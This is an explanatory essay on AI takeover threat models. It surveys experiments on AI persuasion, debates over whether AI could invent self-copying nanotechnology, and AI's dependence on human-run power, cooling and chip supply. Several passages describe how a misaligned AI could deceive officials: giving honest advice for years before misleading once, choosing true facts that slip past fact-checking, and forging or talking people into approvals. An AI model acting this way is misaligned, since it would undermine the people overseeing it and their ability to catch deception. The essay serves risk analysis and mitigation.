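Narayanan and Kapoor consider the condition about self-interest critical, and complain that researchers often overlook it. One well-known evaluation asked people only whether they believed a claim, or whether they would donate a £20 bonus to charity. People often give to charity without any persuasion, so success on such a test is weak evidence that an AI could talk someone into something dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor are unsure how much to allow for the fact that people run out of patience and AI does not.

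Randomness explains a limit on forecasting better than a limit on persuasion. Even the best forecaster can't predict a coin toss, but a person who refuses to hand over their savings usually has a reason, and better wording may not remove it. A lack of training could also limit persuasion, since nobody can run thousands of trials in which officials give up control of something important. An AI might learn part of the skill from ordinary use. The AI Futures Project points out that ChatGPT has a few hundred million conversations a day, although few of them involve asking anyone to make a sacrifice.

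In the same reply, Scott Alexander sees no reason to set the limit of persuasion at the best humans observed so far. He writes that someone who had only ever seen their own village could not have predicted Steve Jobs or Ronald Reagan. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *slightly super persuasion will do* argues that AI should take longer to surpass humans at persuasion than at mathematics. Persuading others has long helped people to have children, so evolution probably improved this skill much more. The contributor admits that language models are already fairly persuasive, which counts against the theory.

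### AI against expert persuaders

Until recently the evidence was mixed. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that some studies found AI at least as persuasive as people and others found it less persuasive, and attributes much of the variation to context.

The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues gave human persuaders a much better chance. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

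The AI systems shifted agreement by about 13 points compared with a chat about a neutral topic. Debaters shifted it by 8.3 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and ordinary people by 4.7. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations in their careers. None of the 275 debaters and laypeople had an estimated effect as large as the AI average. Among participants who had opposed the proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a person.

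The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters for about eight hours, using a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. The coaching narrowed the gap but did not close it. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters.

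The ban on pasting in prepared text made it harder for people to keep up. The persuaders were also strangers to the participants, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that negotiators, politicians or people the listener already trusts might do better. An old friend talking to a minister face to face would be harder for an AI to beat than a debater in a chat window.

AI also did better than campaign advertising. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two experiments with 19,145 people. In one, conversations with AI raised support for giving illegal immigrants in-state college tuition by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. The video lasted at most a minute, whereas the chatbots typically wrote over 600 words, so some of the advantage may come from holding people's attention for longer.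 The total effect would still matter to a campaign that could get voters to talk to the chatbot.

### Why it works and what it costs in accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of what makes AI persuasive. In it, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The models used eight strategies, and the most persuasive was to provide a lot of facts and evidence. This moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the only instruction was to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the listener's moral values were less persuasive than that basic instruction. Each additional claim that could be fact-checked was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

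The 2026 experiments support this explanation. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down, and the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness between the groups of persuaders. But when Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the same instruction to provide information, its persuasive effect fell from 17 points to 13.

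Many people worry more about an AI that has personal information about its target. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes a debate study by Salvi and colleagues (2025) with 900 participants, in which GPT-4 with personal information had a success rate of 64.4 percent. The study also reports that its odds of persuasion were 81.2 percent higher than those of a human without such information. The two figures appear to express the same result, since raising even odds by 81.2 percent gives a 64.4 percent chance. The comparison changes both the persuader and the information, so it can't show how much the information contributed.

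The 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with and without personal information about participants. Knowing a participant's views and, in some versions, details such as age and party added only 0.4 points to the persuasive effect on average, and never more than one point. That is reassuring about advertisers who know someone's age and party, but less so about an AI like Agent-5 that has read a person's email for months, because it would know what the person fears and whom they trust.

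Training for persuasion made more difference. The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict which reply would change someone's mind. That model then chose from at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This added 2.3 points for openly available models, but only about 0.6 for leading commercial ones. It made a small model that could run on a laptop roughly as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o from the year before. The study's trend line predicts that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add only 1.6 points. If the trend held, a thousandfold increase would add about five. A superhuman system might not follow a trend fitted to much weaker models, but nothing in these results suggests that persuasiveness will soon rise sharply.

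The persuasive methods usually made the AI less accurate. Telling a newer version of GPT-4o to provide information reduced its share of accurate claims from 78 to 62 percent. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, with about 30 percent of its claims inaccurate. The average combination moved opinion by 9.4 points, with 16 percent of its claims inaccurate.

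Lying doesn't seem to be what persuades people, though. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The falsehoods may be a by-product of making so many claims. An AI trying to mislead officials could therefore choose true facts that favor its plan and leave out the rest, which ordinary fact-checking would not catch. Participants in the 2026 experiments were also bad at noticing false claims. The share of claims that were false had almost no correlation with whether participants felt the other side had lied.

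### Persuading people to act against their interests

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether AI could persuade people to give away money rather than just change a survey rating. They gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence. The AI's advantage may depend on conversation, because *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) found that the amounts raised by AI-written and human-written appeals differed only slightly.

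Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about the £20 test applies even more strongly to £1, because someone who gives a few pence to a children's charity probably approves of the donation.

A better test was a quiz in which following bad advice cost people money. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid quiz takers for correct answers to ten questions with two options each. Most quiz takers also chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned more when the quiz taker followed their advice. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer.

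People who took the quiz alone got 70 percent right. Scores fell to 62 percent when a paid human tried to mislead them and to 55 percent when Claude did. Claude therefore lowered scores about twice as much as the humans did, although most people still resisted it. In a follow-up study, another model, DeepSeek v3, was better than people at misleading quiz takers but not clearly better overall.

The quiz takers acted against their own interests only because they did not know they were doing so. The quiz is early evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction if that prediction covers people who have been misled about their interests. If it covers only people who understand what they are giving up, none of these experiments tests it. But that narrower prediction would be less reassuring about takeover, because an AI that wanted control would hide from people what they were giving up.

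Long relationships with chatbots may be riskier than a quiz. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor themselves mention "AI psychosis" as an effect that surprised most observers. The term refers to delusions that chatbots seem to encourage by agreeing with their users. This happens to some users without anyone planning it, so it is weak evidence that an AI could do the same to a general it chose.

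### How much opinion would shift

The table shows the size of each effect and how much of it lasted. All effects except those in the quiz are relative to a neutral conversation, a video or no persuasion.

| Experiment | What it measured | Effect of AI | Effect of people | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Agreement, 0–100 | +9.4 on average | Not tested | 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month |
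| Liu and colleagues | Correct answers when misled, compared with taking the quiz alone | −15.1 points | −7.8 points | AI's overall lead in persuasion shrank over ten questions |
| Chen and colleagues | Share supporting in-state tuition | +20.3 points | +13.5 points (video) | Measured right afterwards |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Agreement, 0–100 | About +13 | +8.3 (debaters) | After 5–10 months: AI +1.9, people +0.4 |
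| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Pence donated out of £1 | +21 | +7 (canvassers) | No detectable effect after 4.5 months |

The effect on a whole population is roughly the effect of one conversation, times the share of people reached, times the share of the effect that lasts. Suppose an AI talks to a tenth of a country's adults and raises each person's agreement with a policy by 13 points. Average agreement across the country rises by 13 × 0.1 = 1.3 points. If a seventh of the effect remains ten months later, the shift is 1.3 ÷ 7, or about 0.2 points. Even if the AI reached everyone, less than 2 points would remain.

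These are points on a scale of agreement, so they do not translate directly into votes. But the effect would not need to last if an AI talked to people just before an election, and a shift of a point or so in vote share could decide a close race. The other side might also use AI, which would cancel some of the effect.

The main bottleneck is reaching people. In a country of 50 million adults, talking to a tenth of them for 14 minutes each would take almost 1.2 million hours, which is a year's full-time work for about 650 canvassers. An AI could hold all five million conversations in an evening, but only if five million people were willing to talk. The participants in these experiments were paid, and in their 2025 study Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long political arguments with a chatbot. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in September 2025 that the widely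 predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not happened. Since then, according to the 2026 study, political campaigns and covert influence operations have reportedly begun using AI for two-way text conversations with voters.

An AI could also talk to the same people repeatedly. Hackenburg and colleagues do not know whether the effects would add up, and they leave that question to future research.

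### Gaining the trust of a few people

Takeover stories depend much less on average opinion. Two committee votes decide the ending of *AI 2027*, and an average across thousands of survey participants is a poor predictor of how two particular members would vote.

An AI with access to many officials could look for the few who are easiest to persuade. Suppose one official in a hundred would agree to help it, and one in a hundred of the rest would report the attempt. If the AI approached 500 officials, about five would help and about five would report it. Five reports would probably be enough to stop a conspiracy, although scammers can keep operating despite that many complaints.

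*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that trusting a very capable AI would usually be in a person's interest, and that the difficulty would be noticing the rare occasions when it was not. On this view, people are wrong to imagine the AI as a salesman with a pitch. The AI would be safer waiting until officials asked for its advice. If the paper is right, Narayanan and Kapoor's ceiling on persuasion would seldom matter, because the AI would seldom have to ask anyone for an apparent sacrifice.

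People already ask AI for a lot of advice. Alexander cites a 2025 survey in which 51 percent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. This advice can persuade people who didn't ask to be persuaded. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, 2026) compared how five language models persuade people in everyday conversations with how people do so in Reddit responses. The Reddit responses relied more on negative emotions and on stories from non-experts. Poungpeth suggests this difference may help explain why users see the models as objective.

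People can use an AI often without trusting it, and trust in an AI may be fragile. In the quiz by Liu and colleagues, Claude started about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders, but its lead shrank by about a point with each question. The decline was concentrated in the questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. After quiz takers had clearly seen through one of its false arguments, they followed its advice 60.5 percent of the time, compared with 72.6 percent otherwise. Seeing through a human's false argument barely changed how often they followed that person's advice afterwards.

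But Claude was arguing for the wrong answer about half the time, which makes it hard to keep someone's trust. An AI with hidden goals could give honest advice for years and mislead people only once, when it mattered most. If officials had a 20 percent chance of spotting each false argument, they would have an 89 percent chance of catching at least one out of ten, but only a 20 percent chance of catching the AI if it made just one. They might do even worse on subjects they know little about. An official who relies on the AI because nobody else understands the subject can't recognize a wrong answer the way a quiz taker who already knows the right one can.

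On the other hand, people would probably check the most important decisions most carefully. They also trust an adviser more on some subjects than on others. A patient who accepts everything a doctor says about medicine may still become suspicious if the doctor asks to be named in the will. An AI's advice to monitor it less closely, or to give it control of weapons, should arouse the same suspicion. In *AI 2027*, wishful thinking and the race with China override that suspicion.

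The experiments measure what a stranger can do in one short session, while Agent-5's influence comes from advising the same people for hours a day. A better test would follow officials who used an AI adviser for a year, then check how often they accepted bad advice, asked someone else, or could still decide without it. Researchers could plant harmless errors in the advice, although the study still could not reproduce the pressure of a real crisis.

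Some precautions would help in the meantime. Limiting AI messages to human length and speed eliminated the AI's measured advantage over coached debaters, so this limit might work well for chatbots that argue with voters. It would be less useful for officials, who consult an AI because it can read and write so much. Officials would get more protection from a second adviser with no stake in the first one's plans, such as the personal AI that Vitalik Buterin proposes as a defense against persuasion.

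## Laboratory science: could AI invent its way past slow industry?

An AI that depends on factories has to pay, persuade or deceive the people who build and run them. In the fastest takeover scenarios, the AI avoids this by inventing a technology that makes factories unnecessary. This is usually molecular nanotechnology, machines the size of a cell or smaller that build things molecule by molecule, including copies of themselves.

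Eliezer Yudkowsky has been telling a version of this story for over a decade. A commenter on titotal's *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023) quotes an account in which a superintelligence works out how proteins fold and orders custom proteins from commercial laboratories. It uses the proteins as tools to make better tools, until it can assemble almost anything. It doesn't need to earn money, because it "just moves atoms around".

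Self-copying machines would multiply extremely quickly. If a gram of them doubled every day and never ran short of materials, there would be a ton after 20 days and a million tons after 40. By comparison, the separate robot economy in *AI 2027* would take about a year to double.

### The argument from living cells

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the case for this technology in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, on If Anyone Builds It, the website of their 2025 book. Their best evidence is that self-copying machines already exist. Algae are microscopic solar-powered factories that can double in number in less than a day. Like all cells, they contain ribosomes, which read genetic instructions and string amino acids together into proteins. Nearly the same ribosomes make the proteins of porcupines and fruit flies, and some of those proteins build other materials, such as bone.

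Yudkowsky and Soares think engineers could do much better than cells. Evolution mostly keeps changes that are useful right away, so it rarely finds a design that needs several new parts at once. Freely turning wheels, for example, seem to have evolved only three times, all at the scale of molecules. Proteins also hold their shape mainly through forces at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond. In *Nanosystems* (1992), the engineer Eric Drexler calculated what tiny machines made of stiffer materials could do. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude from this work that self-copying factories could double every hour.

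Cells show that self-copying machines are possible, but the takeover scenario requires self-copying machines that outperform cells. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that airplanes can carry ten thousand times as much as birds. But airplanes can't reproduce, and they outperform birds partly because people make them from materials that only large factories can produce. The AI is supposed to manage without those factories. It could instead reprogram cells, which already reproduce, but nobody has yet got algae to build a computer chip. The AI would need chips, or something to replace them, before it could do without human industry.

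### Objections from chemistry

The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley made the best-known objection. He argued that a machine for placing single atoms would need several "fingers", which would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go of the atoms. Drexler replied in their published exchange, the *Drexler Smalley Debate*, that his designs, like enzymes and ribosomes, neither have nor need such fingers. Cells do build molecules without them, but from a fairly small set of parts and in water, so they are weak evidence that a similar method would work for diamond.

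Other objections concern heat and materials. According to the forum post *Grey goo is unlikely*, large temperature differences can't last at very small scales, so a microscopic machine couldn't melt and shape material as most 3D printers do. Machines made largely of a rare element would also have trouble finding enough of it, just as a shortage of iron often limits the growth of algae. These are good reasons to reject particular designs, but an inventor could look for one that needs no melting and uses common elements. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine machines that get their carbon from the air, as trees do.

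The history of attempts to build such machines is more discouraging. The computational physicist titotal describes a project that Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle led from the early 2000s. They planned to assemble diamond a few atoms at a time and hoped to have commercial "nanofactories" by 2030. One early task was to use a tool to place a single pair of carbon atoms. A tool that small can hold atoms only by bonding to them, which titotal compares to laying a brick by gluing your hand to it, gluing the brick to the foundation and then ripping your hand away. In one set of simulations, the better of two tools failed to deposit the atoms in four out of five attempts. A later paper reported that the same tool worked every time in a more advanced simulation.

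The project's only experimental team, under Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, gave up on diamond after ten months. Only one group had ever managed to image the relevant diamond surface at atomic scale. Without an image, the team couldn't tell whether the atoms had landed in the right place. The theorists had spent years improving the tool without anticipating this problem.

titotal guesses that, at the current pace of research, molecular nanotechnology is at least 60 years away, if it is possible at all. A commenter objected that the pace of human research is a poor guide to what a superintelligence could do, and titotal's estimate does assume no intelligence explosion. A superhuman system would read Moriarty's results and might choose another material on the first day. But it would probably run into new problems of the same kind, whose solutions would not be in the literature.

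Yudkowsky and Soares guess that inventing this technology would mostly take thinking, and that the testing wouldn't have to take very long. They say their book's argument doesn't depend on this guess. The diamond project is evidence against the guess, though only from one small, underfunded effort.

### How long the experiments would take

The time a research program needs for testing is the number of tests times the time per test, divided by the number of tests that run in parallel. Suppose a technology takes 12 steps, each building on the last. At each step researchers must test 100 candidates, each test takes a month, and they can run 10 tests at once. The 1,200 tests take 1,200 × 1 ÷ 10 = 120 months, or ten years.

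An AI whose first guess was always right would cut the number of tests a hundredfold, to 12. Each test depends on the result of the last, so the AI couldn't run them ten at a time and would need 12 months. That would make the program only ten times as fast. People with equipment for 100 tests at once could also finish in a year, by testing every candidate for a step at the same time. To finish sooner, either the AI or the people would need shorter tests or fewer steps.

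*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) uses similar reasoning to explain why Amodei expects AI to transform biology in 5 to 10 years rather than 5 to 10 months. AI could make routine laboratory work perhaps ten times as fast, but human and AI scientists must understand each breakthrough before attempting the next.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply to this objection in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, on the same website. They suggest that an AI could combine many tests into one and untangle the complicated results, since the extra thinking would be easy for it. It could also build devices that run experiments much faster than people do. At one day per test, the 12 steps in the example would take 12 days. Some of this speedup is plausible, because a month-long test may consist mostly of waiting for people to order parts and prepare samples. But the AI would first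 have to get the faster equipment built and working, and cells would still take time to grow.

Simulations can replace some tests. However, titotal notes that the equations of quantum chemistry are too hard to solve exactly, and that good approximate simulations can take days or weeks even on supercomputers. Old data can help, but *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that it can't replace experiments, because scientists need to know what causes what and past observations often show only correlations.

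Better instruments can help researchers build still better ones, so progress might speed up. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) finds that the time each round takes is crucial in a similar feedback loop in AI research. If the first round takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, any number of rounds fits into two years. If every round takes at least a month, at most 12 fit into a year, however large the improvements are.

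### A model of perfect guessing

In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (November 2026), Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, models how much choosing better hypotheses could speed up discovery. In his model, a researcher tests one hypothesis at a time, picking the best one available with probability *β*, which stands for intelligence, and a random one otherwise. If a fraction *r* of the hypotheses would lead to progress, the chance that a test is useful is *β* + (1 − *β*)*r*.

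Luuk gives an ordinary researcher a *β* of 0.1 and a perfect guesser a *β* of 1. If 5 percent of hypotheses are useful, 14.5 percent of the ordinary researcher's tests succeed, so the perfect guesser, whose tests all succeed, is about seven times as fast. As useful hypotheses become rarer, this advantage approaches tenfold but never exceeds it, because at least one in ten of the ordinary researcher's tests still succeeds.

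Luuk also ran simulations in which researchers had to confirm some hypotheses before they could test others. A digital test took 1 unit of time and a physical test took 100. To make every available discovery, the perfect guesser needed an average of 9.4 units with digital tests and 902 with physical ones. If a physical test takes a month, 902 units is about nine months, while the ordinary researcher would need just over seven years.

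Luuk thinks these results create a dilemma for people who expect a fast takeover, because that scenario requires the AI both to be far ahead of humans and to finish soon. When most hypotheses are useful, the AI finishes soon but isn't far ahead. In the easiest simulation, a nearly perfect guesser took 12 units and the ordinary researcher took 22. When most are useless, the AI is far ahead, but mainly because the ordinary researcher wastes so much time. Luuk argues that physical invention involves many useless hypotheses and slow tests, so an AI could be far ahead of people and still take a long time.

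The tenfold limit assumes that ordinary researchers have a *β* of 0.1, a value Luuk chose rather than measured. The nearly perfect guesser was up to 82 times as fast as a researcher who guessed almost at random, and people working on a completely new kind of machine might be closer to random guessing. The model also counts only the time spent on tests, so an AI gains no advantage in it from doing three months of human thinking in an hour. On the other hand, running tests in parallel, which the model doesn't allow, would reduce the AI's lead because it would help poor guessers most.

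Luuk's strongest assumption is that tests always take the same time. Luuk argues that a new instrument needs testing too, but acknowledges that it could make later tests much faster and that the model leaves this out. The model also assumes that each test gives a yes-or-no answer about a single hypothesis. Luuk expects richer results to make little difference, because a perfect guesser already wastes no tests. But a test that confirmed five independent hypotheses at once would save time even for a perfect guesser.

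The dilemma is a good objection to stories in which new physical technology appears within days. It is weaker against slower stories, because Luuk counts minutes to a couple of weeks as fast and months to years as slow. Nine months would count as slow, but in *AI 2027* Agent-5 and its successor spend more than two years preparing their attack. An AI also doesn't have to be much faster than people at inventing something that people aren't trying to invent.

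Luuk doesn't claim that the need for experiments would protect people from every kind of attack. Digital tests can be very fast, and an AI that already had the knowledge it needed would have nothing to discover. Luuk therefore recommends requiring approval for important actions. In the digital simulations, adding ten slow approval steps made the nearly perfect guesser take about five times as long, but the ordinary researcher only 1.6 times as long. The better guesser wasted little time otherwise, so waiting made up more of its total. Approvals protect people only if the AI can't forge them or talk someone into giving them.

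### Mathematics and the laboratory

AI has made its fastest progress in fields where a computer can check the answer. On November 20, 2026, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines long, too long for people to check by hand, but it was written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

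*When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) gives other examples. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had produced after the company gave it about 4,000 open problems. An average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. DeBardeleben also looked at a public table of the largest known networks of a certain kind. By October 7, people had reported 192 new records in 2026, affecting 80 of the table's 126 entries. The timing suggests that AI helped, though DeBardeleben cautions that it doesn't prove this.

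Progress is less dramatic when someone has to test the answer in a laboratory. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of attaching to all five targets. Specialized models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. About 11 percent of the designs worked, according to *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (UA.News, 2026).

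A success rate of about one in nine is impressive for a general-purpose model. At that rate, scientists have to test about nine designs to find one that works, so a perfect designer would need about a ninth as many tests. But laboratories can often test many proteins in one batch, in which case the perfect designer would save much less than eight-ninths of the time. A protein that attaches to its target is also a long way from a machine that can copy itself.

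Many scientists already have more ideas than they can test. For *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages, such as testing and checking. The survey relies on scientists' own impressions of AI that is far from superhuman. A better AI might choose hypotheses so well that fewer needed testing, but it would also produce many more of them.

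DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, expects the same shift if AI becomes better than people at all scientific work a computer can do. Such an AI could help choose which experiments to run, but it could not use measurements that nobody had made. Letting AI run laboratory instruments could help, especially where samples and procedures are standard. But an AI inventing an entirely new kind of machine would often need procedures that no laboratory had used.

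### Which limits are physical

Some limits on a superhuman system come from physics or mathematics, and others only from how people do science and build AI today. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, discusses both kinds. The table sorts the limits that matter most for invention.

| Limit | Where it comes from | What could ease it |
|---|---|---|
| Signals can't travel faster than light, and computing takes energy | Physics | Nothing removes it, but computers can become more efficient |
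| Experiments and construction take time | Partly physics, partly present equipment | Simulations, faster instruments, a different material or organism |
| Measurements are never perfectly precise | Partly physics, partly present instruments | Better instruments, up to a point |
| Some problems take too long to solve exactly | Mathematics | Approximate answers, which are often good enough |
| AI may run out of good training data | Present AI methods | Simulated data and data from the AI's own experiments |
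| AI may be unable to form concepts that people don't have | Possibly present AI methods | Learning directly from the world |

The limits from physics and mathematics leave a lot of room for what AI could do, although they sound the most serious. Predicting how a protein folds is extremely hard in the worst case, even in simplified mathematical versions of the problem, yet AlphaFold does well on many of the proteins found in nature. Genewein and colleagues say it is hard to tell from such limits whether a superintelligence could achieve a particular feat, such as curing aging. It is also hard to tell from them whether it could build self-copying machines.

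Whether AI can form new concepts is also uncertain. Genewein and colleagues think a present-day model trained only on pre-Newtonian knowledge would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) proposes testing this ability in artificial worlds with hidden laws. If AI could discover simple theories there but made no comparable advances in real physics, the remaining laws of nature might be too complicated to find or too hard to test.

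Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* recommends choosing one specific technology, stating how capable the AI is and what equipment it has, and then estimating how long the work would take. The estimate for self-copying machines would depend mostly on how many steps must happen in order and how short each test could be. Neither number is known, and the diamond project suggests that researchers discover some of the steps only when they get stuck.

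Until its machines could copy themselves, the AI would also rely on people to run the laboratories, repair the instruments and deliver the supplies. The longer the project took, the more time those people would have to wonder what it was for.

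## The human workers that AI depends on

Staff at AI labs are a tiny part of the workforce behind an AI. Other people keep the power on, fix the cooling, make the chips and mine the materials, and most of them don't think of themselves as working for an AI. If they all stopped, every AI would eventually stop too. How much this protects people depends on how soon an AI would start to fail without these workers and how many of them it needs.

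### What would fail first

The table lists what people do for each input and roughly how long AI could manage if they stopped. The entries for repairs, mines and chip-making machines are rough inferences rather than published estimates.

| Input | What people do | How soon their absence would matter |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling | Maintain chillers and pumps, restart them after a failure | Minutes after a breakdown |
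| Backup power | Deliver diesel, maintain generators | Half a day or more after the grid fails |
| Grid electricity | Watch control rooms, supply fuel, repair lines | About a day |
| Repairs in data centers | Replace failed chips, cables and power equipment | Days to months, as faults build up |
| Refined materials | Purify gases, silicon and chemicals | Weeks to months |
| Transport | Drive trucks, sail ships, fill containers | Hours for diesel, weeks for overseas materials |
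| Mines | Dig and process quartz, cobalt and rare earths | Probably months, once stocks run out |
| Chip-making machines | Build, install and service them | Probably weeks for servicing, years for new machines |
| Chips | Run the plants and fix what goes wrong | Gradually, over five to seven years |

*When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?*, a Straight Dope column by SDStaff Una, answers a reader who asked how long the power would last if zombies overran the power company. Una, who has spent months in power plant control rooms, wrote that a coal plant typically needs an operator to respond to a critical alarm every one to three hours. Many coal plants would shut themselves down within 12 to 18 hours. Nuclear plants might run for a few days to a week, and most hydroelectric plants for days or weeks. But the plants share a grid, so failures would spread, and Una guessed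 that most of the United States and Canada would be dark within 24 hours.

The column was written when coal supplied about half of American electricity. Gas has since replaced much of it, but the experts Una asked thought gas pipelines would hold their pressure for only one to three days, so the answer has probably not changed much.

A superhuman AI could keep the grid running longer than it would run with an empty control room, because answering alarms and balancing the load are mostly thinking tasks. If it had access to the controls, it could also cut off homes and offices to save power for itself. Una writes that human operators with some warning could do something similar by isolating small groups of plants. Nuclear plants might then run for a year or more before refueling, while coal plants typically have enough coal on site for 45 to 60 days. Someone would still have to drive the bulldozer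 that pushes the coal onto the conveyor. An AI that controlled the grid but had no workers might therefore last for months, until something broke that it could not repair.

Most data centers rely on diesel generators when the grid fails, according to Uptime Institute's *Energy crisis elevates the importance of fuel management* (2026). The institute's standard requires at least 12 hours of fuel on site, the trade magazine Mission Critical reports. Data centers can tolerate a cooling failure only for minutes, according to slides from the Uptime Institute (2023). Cundall's *Why the seconds after failure matter to data centre cooling* describes tanks of chilled water that provide a little more time while the chillers restart.

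People also cause many of these failures. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) found that human error contributed to nine in ten data center outages. An AI might make fewer mistakes, but parts would still wear out. AI training already stops and restarts repeatedly because components fail.

A halt in chip production would shut AI down more slowly. AI Impacts estimates that a GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI, lasts about five to seven years. If a data center's chips last six years and their ages are evenly spread, it loses a sixth of them each year without replacements, and half after three years. The IMF (2025) notes that nearly all advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan by a single company, TSMC. The machines that print the finest patterns on those chips all come from Veldhoven, a small Dutch town, according to GLOBAÏA, which maps the AI supply chain.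 A strike there would stop AI from growing long before it shut down any AI already running.

### The helium shortage

Chip plants use helium, a refined material, to carry heat away during manufacturing. When the Iran war closed the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, it cut off about 30 percent of the world's supply, according to Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026). Neon could do the same job but might cost 10,000 times as much. An American official warned that helium "could be a single point of failure", as St. John reported in *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors* (2026).

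Chipmakers can store about six weeks' worth of helium, according to a consultant quoted in Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat to chipmaking*. South Korea had bought 64.7 percent of its helium imports from Qatar. If Korean chipmakers relied on Qatar to the same extent and found no other supplier, their stocks would have lasted about nine weeks (6 ÷ 0.647). But TechInsights' *The Iran War's Helium disconnect update* found no sign that they were running short after ten weeks. Wang's *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (2026) reported that the United States had become the leading source for all three by July. TSMC also recycles 80 to 90 percent of the helium it uses. In November, a chemist told Marketplace that she had not heard of any company shutting its plants.

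Chip production kept going because people at many companies found new suppliers and used less helium. An AI in a working economy would benefit from the same resourcefulness, so it could survive a refusal by a few suppliers. But if everyone stopped working, the AI would have to replace all of its helium instead of 30 percent, without any workers to load the ships.

### When AI could manage alone

In her January 2026 post, Cotra defines self-sufficient AI as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots that support them, that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely "if every human being suddenly dropped dead". AI systems that could last only a few months on stored coal would not count. AI systems that had the necessary skills would not count either if people still ran the power plants because nobody had put robots in them.

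Cotra thinks such a population of AIs might exist within five years, and more likely than not within ten. In their Asterisk debate, Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens.

Building a superhuman system would settle only part of this disagreement, because Lee had already said he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary thinking ability within ten years. He expects the delay to come from the physical world, where he has seen promising technology spread slowly. Six years before the debate, he wrote that sidewalk delivery robots seemed about to be everywhere. The company he visited has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere, and he can't say exactly why.

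Cotra expects the AI industry to move faster than that. She thinks AI companies, chip plants and their suppliers will race to automate their work as soon as AI can do it, because automation will make them more money. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay this by more than a couple of years. If suppliers were slow, AI companies could take over the work themselves. This is more convincing for a chip plant with a long waiting list than for a mine that sells most of its output to other industries.

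It is also hard to judge progress from the share of work that machines already do. Cotra points out in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that removing all the people from any major sector of the economy would still reduce its output to zero. A modern farm has far better machines than a medieval one, but without people its tractors would sit in the field. Even if machines did 99 percent of the work, production without people might still be zero. Cotra calls the point at which it first rises above zero "adequacy". She thinks AI research may be very close to adequacy, but that chip and power production will take longer, because AI has to learn many physical skills and someone has to build enough robots.

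### Know-how and the last 1 percent

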